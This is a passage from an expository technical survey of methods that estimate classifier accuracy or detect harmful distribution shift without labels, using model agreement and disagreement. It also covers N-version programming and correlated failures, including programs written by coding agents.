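3. Fit a line to the pairs' agreement rates on the probit scale, and check that the points lie close to it.
4. Put each model's familiar accuracy into the equation of that line and convert the result back to a percentage.

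For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A network with 95% accuracy on clear images has a probit value of 1.645, which the line converts to 1.192, or 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line for true accuracy had a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, which gives 87.4%. The method would therefore overestimate the fog accuracy of a typical network with 95% clear-image accuracy by about one percentage point.

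A refined version, ALine-D, also uses each model's agreement with the others on the shifted data. On the probit scale, the average of two models' unknown accuracies on the shifted data should equal their agreement on that data plus a correction. The correction is the slope *a* times their average accuracy minus their agreement, both measured on familiar data and also on the probit scale. Each pair gives one equation, and three or more models give enough equations to solve for every model's accuracy.

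Baek and colleagues tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 benchmarks. The table compares ALine-D with a simpler method that uses agreement itself as the accuracy estimate. R² measures how closely points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit, and errors are in percentage points.

| Shifted data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error of ALine-D | Average error of plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
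| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images from new years and regions | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras in new places) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

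On the last two datasets, the accuracy line does not hold. Networks that were equally accurate on familiar data had very different accuracies at the new hospital. But the agreement line did not hold either, so a user without labels would have known not to trust the prediction. Competing methods, most of which rely on a model's confidence, offer no such check.

Passing this check does not guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement followed a line almost perfectly, but its slope differed from that of the accuracy line by a statistically significant amount, and the accuracy estimates were off by nearly four points on average. The slopes also fail to match for other models, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Baek and colleagues do not know why neural networks are different. Because the procedure uses only the inputs, the models' answers and the labels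 for the familiar data, its estimate would stay the same if the correct labels for the shifted data changed, even though the true accuracy would change. This is a reason to look for upper bounds on error instead, which some researchers do by training models to disagree.

### Foundation models need the right kind of randomness

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks trained from scratch. A foundation model is a large model already trained on a huge general dataset. Developers often adapt it to a task with a little extra training, called fine-tuning. Several fine-tuned copies of the same model may remain so similar that they make the same mistakes on shifted data.

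*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making the copies differ: random initial weights for the final layer, a different order of examples, and different subsets of the examples. Only the random final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the copies agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, although their accuracy had fallen. For classifiers built on CLIP, a model that links images and text, the accuracy estimates on distorted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37% with reordered examples and 36% with different subsets. All three methods had worked in networks trained from scratch.

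Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. In the same paper, researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, which had been trained on different mixtures of text. The models' accuracies all fell on one line, and their agreement followed a matching line. After the researchers set aside datasets where agreement did not follow a line closely, ALine-D's errors for question answering ranged from about 2% to 6% of the true score. But agreement did not reliably predict accuracy for foundation models without fine-tuning, which is a serious limitation because many people now use language models just by giving them instructions.

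### Where the pattern breaks

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, compared 19 image classifiers on distorted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that both lines become less clear as calibration error grows. They also compared the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers. The best such measure gave more accurate estimates on 17 of 22 distortions with clear agreement lines. But comparing top answers had the lowest median error over all the CIFAR-10 distortions, including those without clear lines.

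*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison so far, tested ten label-free methods with 1,444 models on 29 shifted datasets. It scored how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking and a negative value means the method tends to prefer the worse models. The agreement method's correlation exceeded 0.7, the paper's threshold for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets, more than any other method. Its correlation was 0.99 on distorted CIFAR-10 images, but −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on chest X-rays from a patient group that is difficult for models.

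Many of the failures involve spurious correlations, patterns that help on the training data but mislead elsewhere. In the CelebA dataset of faces, most of the training photographs show blond women and dark-haired men, so networks learn to use a person's sex as a clue to hair colour. Yu and colleagues tested such networks on blond men, whom the networks confidently classify as not blond. Networks that share this shortcut agree on the wrong answer, and the agreement method's correlation was only 0.16. The method worked about as well as usual when Yu and colleagues tested each PACS category separately. Those groups of images are also narrow, but they don't have a strong spurious correlation.

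Overall accuracy can hide groups of examples on which otherwise better models do worse. Suppose one model has 80% accuracy on familiar data and another has 90%, and the shifted data contain 900 ordinary images and 100 with a misleading background. The first model might get 75% of the ordinary images and 50% of the others right, while the second gets 87% and 30%. The second model's total accuracy would still be higher, at 81.3% compared with 72.5%, and the two models would appear to follow the usual upward line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of this kind in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and searched for examples that the models with the best familiar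 accuracy tended to get wrong, separating these from examples that are simply hard. Finding these groups required labels for the shifted data.

The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks show a clean accuracy line because they leave out the harmful shifts in spurious correlations they are supposed to test. Both papers are about accuracy, but they also weaken the case for agreement-on-the-line, because much of its good record comes from benchmarks with clean accuracy lines.

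Instead of estimating the overall error rate, one can look for the individual inputs on which models agree but are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) does this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Such a detector can be judged by the chance that it ranks a random false agreement as more suspect than a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. With one type of probe, a score that needs no labels reached 0.77, while a detector trained on labelled examples reached 0.66 if they came from other datasets and 0.73 if they came from the target data. With another type of probe, training on labels from the target data gave 0.82, but even that detector would rank a correct agreement as more suspect than a false one about 18% of the time.

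## Training models to disagree in order to detect shifted data

Networks trained from different seeds may agree on unfamiliar data because training led them all to the same kind of solution, even if other solutions fit the training data equally well. Researchers can search for those other solutions by training a second model to match a classifier on familiar data and contradict it on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. If the second model easily does both, the familiar data do not determine how to label the new inputs. If it fails, all models of that kind that fit the familiar data probably give similar answers on the new inputs.

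In the linear model with two weights, the training example does not constrain w₂. Random starting values of about 0.1 make the ensemble members differ only slightly, but training them to disagree could push w₂ to 10 without changing the prediction for the training example.

### Rejecting inputs that the training data do not settle

The theory behind this comes from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), which studies selective classifiers, meaning classifiers that can decline to answer. A classifier that must always answer cannot guarantee few errors on arbitrary new data, because an adversary who finds one input it gets wrong can submit that input repeatedly. Errors can also accumulate without an adversary. For example, a classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes.

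Their algorithm, Rejectron, works on yes/no questions:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
2. Search the same class of models for a model c that agrees with h on nearly all the training inputs but contradicts it on many of the new ones.
3. Reject every input on which h and c differ.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no such c exists.

Suppose the correct rule is one of the models in the class. It agrees with h on nearly all the training data, because h learned from correct labels. If h were wrong on many of the remaining new inputs, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search could continue. So when the search ends, h is wrong on few of the remaining inputs, even though nobody has identified the correct rule.

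The guarantee limits the sum of the rate at which the classifier answers new inputs wrongly and the rate at which it rejects familiar ones. With n training examples and n new inputs, this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d measures the complexity of the model class. Without a shift, ordinary learning achieves an error rate of about d/n, which is much smaller. The guarantee does not limit how many new inputs the classifier rejects, so it may reject all of them if they look nothing like the familiar ones.

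The argument also holds only if the correct rule stays the same and belongs to the model class. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best model in the class is wrong on a small share η of both the familiar and the new data, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of √η. If η is 1%, √η is 10%, so a slightly unsuitable model class can weaken the guarantee considerably.

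### Detectron

Rejectron assumes perfect optimisation and has no protection against overfitting. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned the idea into a practical test called Detectron. It decides whether a whole batch of new inputs, perhaps only ten of them, has shifted in a way that could make a classifier unreliable. For neural networks, it works as follows:

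1. Copy the classifier and train the copy on the labelled training data together with the new batch. The copy should get the training data right and avoid the original's answers on the batch.
2. Give each new input a weight of 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the batch. Contradicting the entire batch then counts for less than getting one more training example right.
3. Remove the inputs that the copy contradicts and train another copy on the rest, up to five copies in total. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch that at least one copy contradicts.
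4. Repeat the procedure on many batches of familiar data that the classifier has not seen, each of the same size.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new batch is higher than on 95% of the familiar batches.

For yes/no questions, contradicting the original means learning the opposite label. With K classes, the loss for each new input is

−(sum of log p over all classes except the original answer) / (K − 1)

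where p is the probability that the copy gives to a class. This loss is lowest when the copy gives the original answer no probability and divides it evenly among the others.

The test needs the comparison with familiar batches because large networks can memorise arbitrary answers. With enough training, the copies disagree with the original model on every input, familiar or not, and the test becomes useless. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore limit the training and stop it early if accuracy on other familiar data falls by more than 5%. A second version of Detectron compares the entropy of the models' average predictions instead of their disagreement rate.

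They tested both versions on three shifts. A CIFAR-10 classifier had 87% accuracy on familiar images and 77% on the newly collected CIFAR-10.1. The accuracy of a classifier that detects cancer in Camelyon17 tissue slides fell from 93% to 81% on slides from a new hospital. The third model predicted heart disease from nine measurements, such as age and blood pressure. It was trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Its chance of ranking a random ill patient above a random healthy one fell from 88% to 70%.

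The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second row shows the best result from seven existing methods, chosen separately for each column.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 slides | Camelyon17, 50 slides | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
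| Disagreement in a deep ensemble | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Best existing method | 33% | 74% | 42% | 89% | 15% | 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

The Camelyon17 results are the clearest evidence for deliberately searching for models that disagree. With 50 slides, disagreement between networks trained from different seeds detected the new hospital in only 13% of trials, compared with 96% for networks trained to disagree. Other solutions that fitted the training data evidently existed, but changing the seed rarely produced them. The heart disease comparison is weaker evidence because Detectron used decision trees while the deep ensemble used neural networks. On that dataset, a method that trains a classifier to tell new patients from familiar ones also caught up with Detectron at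 40 patients, and several other methods did at 100.

All three shifts reduced performance, so we cannot tell from these results how often Detectron flags harmless shifts. It counts a shift as harmful if models that do well on familiar data disagree more on the new data, whether or not the deployed model makes more mistakes. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that alarms can cause harm. If hospitals B and C can use a model but hospital D cannot because Detectron raised an alarm there, patients at D may receive worse care. They recommend collecting more diverse data as the main remedy.

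### Monitoring models after deployment

Detectron needs the original training data and new training runs for every batch it checks, but hospitals may be unable to keep patient data for this purpose. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces D3M, a monitor that does all its training in advance. The last layer of the network learns a distribution over possible class scores for each input. D3M draws many samples from these distributions, finds the sample that disagrees most with the average prediction, and compares that sample's disagreement rate with rates from familiar data.

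The sampled scores mostly led to the same answers, so D3M draws each answer at random from the class probabilities instead of always taking the most likely class. Its disagreement therefore reflects both how spread out those probabilities are for each input and differences between possible models.

With 50 inputs, D3M detected the shift in 74% of trials on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on heart disease, compared with 83%, 96% and 82% for Detectron's disagreement test. The comparison probably favors D3M, because it was allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, while Detectron's figures match those published for a 5% rate. D3M's results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on heart disease.

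Besides convenience, D3M's main advantage is that it may raise fewer false alarms. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then tracked its performance in half-year steps. Performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. The researchers also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages. Performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected this.

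CALD, a newer monitor, has a mixed record on harmless shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents it for foundation models for tables, which receive labelled examples along with each new case and make predictions without further training. CALD briefly trains the last part of the model to fit a small labelled set while contradicting the model's own predictions on a new batch. These goals conflict on familiar data, which keeps the error on the labelled set high. They interfere less on shifted data, so the error falls, and CALD raises an alarm when it is unusually low.

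CALD was tested with two foundation models on 14 datasets, using batches of 128 inputs. In seven of the datasets, the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, the threshold for counting it as harmful. With whichever foundation model worked better, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of these seven datasets and 71% on the other. The choice of model mattered a lot. On Camelyon17, CALD detected only 19% of the shifted batches with the weaker model.

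On the seven harmless shifts, CALD with the better model raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four datasets and 76% of the time on a fifth. It nearly always raised an alarm on the other two. One of these covered hospital readmissions among diabetes patients, where the model was 2.3 points more accurate on the new data than on the old.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues show why a monitor that uses only inputs cannot track harm perfectly. A change in the data affects accuracy only if it changes how many inputs fall where the model makes mistakes. The monitor also reacts to changes among inputs that the model gets right, and it cannot distinguish the two kinds of change without labels. The researchers also prove that CALD works for sufficiently extreme shifts, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked met the proof's condition.

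### An upper bound on the error rate

A second model can also help estimate how bad a shift might be. Agreement-on-the-line gives a single estimate of accuracy, which may be too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, instead look for an upper limit on a classifier's error. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as

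Δ(h, c) = disagreement on the new data − disagreement on the familiar data

If c is the correct labelling rule, disagreement with c is simply error. Therefore

error of h on new data = error of h on familiar data + Δ(h, correct rule)

Nobody can calculate the last term without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace the correct rule with a critic, a model trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct rule, then

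error of h on new data ≤ error of h on familiar data + Δ(h, critic) + allowance for sampling

Suppose a classifier has a 5% error rate on familiar data, and a critic disagrees with it on 4% of familiar inputs and 29% of new ones. The discrepancy is 25 percentage points, so the bound on the classifier's error on new data is 30% before the allowance for sampling error. With 5,000 inputs of each kind and 99% confidence, the allowance adds about 4.8 points.

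The bound is only "almost" provable because it depends on a condition on the critic that nobody can check without labels. Apart from sampling error, that condition is equivalent to the bound itself. Rosenfeld and Garg defend the condition by arguing that the critic is trained to approach the worst case for a particular classifier, whereas the correct rule is not chosen to make that classifier fail. They also cite evidence that simple rules applied to a network's internal features can remain accurate under shift. If every simple rule that fits the familiar data implies a low error on the new data, they consider it more likely that the error is low than that the correct rule is very complicated.

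They tested the bound on 11 image datasets with several training methods. The critic used either all the features in the network's last layers or only the scores for each class. The table compares both versions with ATC, one of the best existing estimates based on a model's confidence. A bound holds if the true error is no higher than predicted. The last column covers networks trained by domain-adversarial methods, which train the network to produce similar features for familiar and new data.

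| Method | Average gap from true error, ordinary training | Bound holds, ordinary training | Bound holds, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic using all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using class scores, no sampling allowance | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

ATC is designed to give an accurate estimate rather than an upper limit, so even an unbiased version would be too low about half the time. It was too low in 70% of the ordinary cases. The critics' bounds were much more conservative but also much looser. Restricting the critic to class scores almost halved the average gap, but it also removed some of the rules the critic could use to disagree with the classifier. After domain-adversarial training, few such rules remained in the class scores, and a quarter of the bounds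 failed.

A weak search also makes the bound too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) that minimizing the losses used by Detectron and by Rosenfeld and Garg can fail to find the greatest disagreement when there are more than two classes. For example, suppose there are ten classes, the familiar and new data have equal weight, and an input is half as common in the familiar data as in the new data. The critic should contradict the classifier on that input, because this adds twice as much wanted disagreement on the new data as unwanted disagreement on the familiar data. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the critic gives the classifier's answer a probability of 1/3 and each of the other nine classes 2/27, or about 7%. The classifier's answer is then still the critic's most likely one, so the two agree.

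Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the original answer. Unlike the old loss, it doesn't require the critic to divide the remaining probability evenly among the other answers, so the critic can put it all on one. The new loss found a larger discrepancy than the old one in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. On a five-class version of the heart disease task, it raised Detectron's chance of ranking a shifted batch of ten patients above a familiar one from 82% to 91%. Even with the new loss, the error bounds failed more often than they should have at strict confidence levels.

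Forcing too much disagreement makes the bound needlessly high, because the critic then contradicts the classifier even where familiar and new data overlap and the labels already show the right answer. *ODD* (2025) reduces the pressure to disagree in these regions, which gave tighter bounds in experiments on artificial data.

### Training ensemble members to use different features

The same technique can produce better ensembles. Suppose all the cows in a training set stand on grass and all the camels on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background both get every training image right, but they disagree on a cow in the desert. Networks tend to learn whichever feature is simpler, so training with different seeds may produce several classifiers that all rely on the background.

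*Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) introduces D-BAT, which trains ensemble members one after another. Each member fits the labelled data, and training penalises later members for agreeing with earlier ones on a separate set of unlabelled inputs. Suppose colour and shape each have the value 0 or 1 and always match the label in training, and the first model learns to use colour. The unlabelled inputs include colour 0 with shape 1, which the first model labels 0, and colour 1 with shape 0, which it labels 1. To disagree on both, the second model must label them 1 and 0 respectively, as a shape classifier would.

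Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits whose colour always corresponded to the digit in training. When they assigned the colours at random, an ordinary network had 12% accuracy, while the better of two D-BAT models had 90%. On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80% to 93% with unlabelled slides from the test hospital, and to 89% with slides from a different one. D-BAT made little difference on photographs and drawings of household and office objects, where the training data had no such obvious shortcut.

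D-BAT ensembles were also less confident than deep ensembles on unfamiliar images. In one test, ensembles of four networks trained on five of the CIFAR-10 categories classified images from CIFAR-100. Deep ensembles often gave one category a probability above 90%, while most D-BAT predictions were below 70%. D-BAT reduced accuracy on familiar images slightly, from 92% to 91.2%.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, which trains several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. It makes the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled data as statistically independent as possible, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting another's. Rewarding contradiction instead could produce a head that uses the same feature as another and reverses its answers on the new data. After training, people label a few of the inputs on which the heads differ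 most, and keep the head that gets the most of these right.

Lee and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images of water birds and land birds. They removed every training image with a mismatched background, so that water birds always appeared on water and land birds on land. The test images included all four combinations of bird and background, and the table shows each method's accuracy on its worst combination.

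| Method, with two members or heads | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with extra labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that the extra labels alone explain almost none of the improvement. The labels helped only when one of the candidates had learned to recognise the birds. Choosing that candidate still requires someone who knows the right answer for a few mismatched images, and there may be no such answers for choosing among AIs given different rules for reasoning about moral questions.

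DivDis did less well on CelebA, the dataset of faces in which sex is a misleading clue to hair colour. On the standard version of the dataset, its accuracy on the worst group was 55%, while a method called JTT reached 81% when researchers tuned it with labels identifying the groups. When they tuned both methods by average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 41% and DivDis stayed at 55%.

### Errors outside the search

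Training models to disagree can only reveal alternatives that the chosen type of model can represent. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes separated by a curved boundary. If the models can learn only straight boundaries, all those that fit the training points may agree on the new points, even where they are wrong. More flexible models can learn the curve, but they can also learn many wrong boundaries, so they disagree even on points close to the training data, which leads to more alarms.

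Fixed features limit the search in a similar way. If a network's features encode an object's colour but not its shape, no critic that uses those features can disagree on the basis of shape. Pagliardini and colleagues therefore train each member as a complete network. But their method can fail if the unlabelled images are easy to tell apart from the training images. The second model can then keep using the background on images that resemble the training images and reverse its answers on the rest, so it disagrees as required without learning anything about the animals.

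Errors in the labels are harder to detect this way, because every candidate must reproduce them. If annotators gave one breed of dog the wrong name, a critic that fits the labels has little room to disagree with the classifier on new photographs of that breed, so a monitor raises no alarm and the error bound stays low. The bound limits how often the classifier departs from the annotators' rule, so it does not cover mistakes the classifier learned from them.

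## Twenty-seven programs written independently to one specification

Most of the ensembles so far had members that learned from the same examples, an obvious source of shared errors. N-version programming, a software engineering method from the 1970s, is meant to avoid such errors by having several teams each write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the programs on each input and uses the majority's answer.

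By the 1980s engineers relied on this idea in dangerous settings. The Airbus A310 had two separately developed programs for its wing flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the correct answers. Both uses depend on the assumption that separately written programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

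### One million simulated radar readings

Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the other 18. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To do this, the program checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results into a decision. Each program produced 241 yes/no outputs per input, including intermediate results.

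The students received 15 worked examples and could use reference books, but were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used different tests for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

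Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs.

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Programs written far apart also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them.

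No input caused more than eight programs to fail, so comparing the outputs of all 27 would have revealed every failure the experiment recorded. A failure is more likely to go unnoticed with only two or three programs, which is all most projects could afford. The experiment also could not detect an error that all 27 programs shared with the reference program, though Knight and Leveson thought this very unlikely.

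Voting still helped. Across all groups of three programs, the majority failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that these are averages, and that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

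### The faults that coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision. A cosine hardly changes near 0 degrees, so two different small angles can have cosines that the programs treat as equal.

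Other programs tested whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Because of this, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

Some of the faults that did not coincide were simple slips, such as using the wrong index to look up a number in a list. Knight and Leveson hypothesize that compilers and tests catch such slips more easily than misunderstandings, so the faults that remain are more likely to be shared by several programs. Test designers may also have the same misunderstandings as the programmers.

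### Criticism of the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They argued that the programmers' working methods were too casual, that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow very different solutions. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults that the UCLA team removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

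Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, not whether they contain identical faults. Many of the faults behind their joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. The UCLA researchers had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA specification, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, left less room for diversity than their own.

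Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected to the definition of joint failure. If two of three programs fail but give different outputs, he argued, there is no majority for a wrong answer, and the disagreement reveals the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that cannot produce an answer when it needs one has still failed. That is true for an aircraft, but not where disagreement only has to alert a human expert.

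The objection made little difference to the results. When researchers repeated the votes separately for each of the 241 outputs, the system failures were the same. Each output has only one wrong value, so whenever the majority failed, at least two programs must have given the same wrong value for at least one output.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment used a development method close to the one their critics recommended, one of those critics took part, and the failures were again not independent. This weakens the claim that casual methods caused the original result, although students wrote the programs in all of these experiments.

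### Difficulty as a common cause

Programs can fail together even if their authors never copy or communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this by giving each input a difficulty t, the probability that a randomly chosen program written to the specification fails on it. Two independently chosen programs both fail on that input with probability t². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

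failure rate of one program = mean of t

joint failure rate of two programs = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t

If failures were independent, the joint rate would be (mean of t)². The true joint rate is this plus the variance of t, which cannot be negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs, but they actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.25%, a hundred times as often. If one program fails, the input must be among the difficult ones, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

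Harder inputs also make disagreement a less reliable warning. On an input of difficulty t with a yes-or-no answer, two programs disagree with probability 2t(1 − t) and are both wrong with probability t². When at least one program fails, the two therefore disagree 95% of the time at a difficulty of 0.1, 67% at 0.5 and only 18% at 0.9.

Adding programs to a vote makes it less reliable on inputs with a difficulty above 0.5. At a difficulty of 0.6, a majority of three fails 64.8% of the time, and larger groups fail more often. Voting helps on easier inputs, but less than the independence formula implies. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of inputs and no input has a difficulty above 0.1. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion then takes 17 programs, whereas the independence formula gives five.

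These results are averages over all the programs that people might have written, so a particular pair could have no failures in common. Engineers usually cannot find out how difficult each input is, because this would take many programs and a way to check their answers. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure how often programs fail together instead of assuming it.

Measuring how often programs fail together soon becomes impractical as they become more reliable. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 4,600 uses without a failure. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent, but confirming a rate that low would take about 4.6 million uses without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of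 Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

### Different development methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats all programs as products of the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams develop by different methods, for example with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each input then has a difficulty a for one method and b for the other, and

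joint failure rate = mean of ab = (mean of a × mean of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.5 for method A and 0 for method B, another 1% have a difficulty of 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and all others have a difficulty of 0 for both. Two programs from the same method fail together on 0.25% of inputs, while a program from A and a program from B never fail together.

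Mixing methods also limits joint failures when the covariance is positive. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, ab is at most the average of a² and b². The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is therefore at most the average of the rates for two A programs and two B programs. But if B produces much worse programs than A, a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two A programs. In majority votes among three programs, combining methods can do worse than using one alone, even if the methods are equally reliable.

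The evidence for negative covariance is weak. Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's experiment and a negative one in another experiment, where researchers had deliberately inserted errors into programs. Littlewood and colleagues consider the second case rather contrived.

### Repetitions with language models

Language models have made it much cheaper to write several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original missile specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that can write and run code. They combined five agent systems with 23 models from several companies and three programming languages, for 69 attempts. Forty-eight of the programs passed 200 tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

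Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the joint failures apparently came from one geometric mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which can be checked by finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, this circle is larger than the smallest one, so the check may fail even though the points fit. Programs in all three languages contained the mistake.

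Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, one program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all individual failures, and the other two programs in a group can usually outvote it. Voting was less effective against mistakes that several programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. The experiment also covers only one task, with one program for each combination of agent, model and language.

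Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 programming problems with 12 models, five languages and three prompt styles. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of the program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, the average was 72%.

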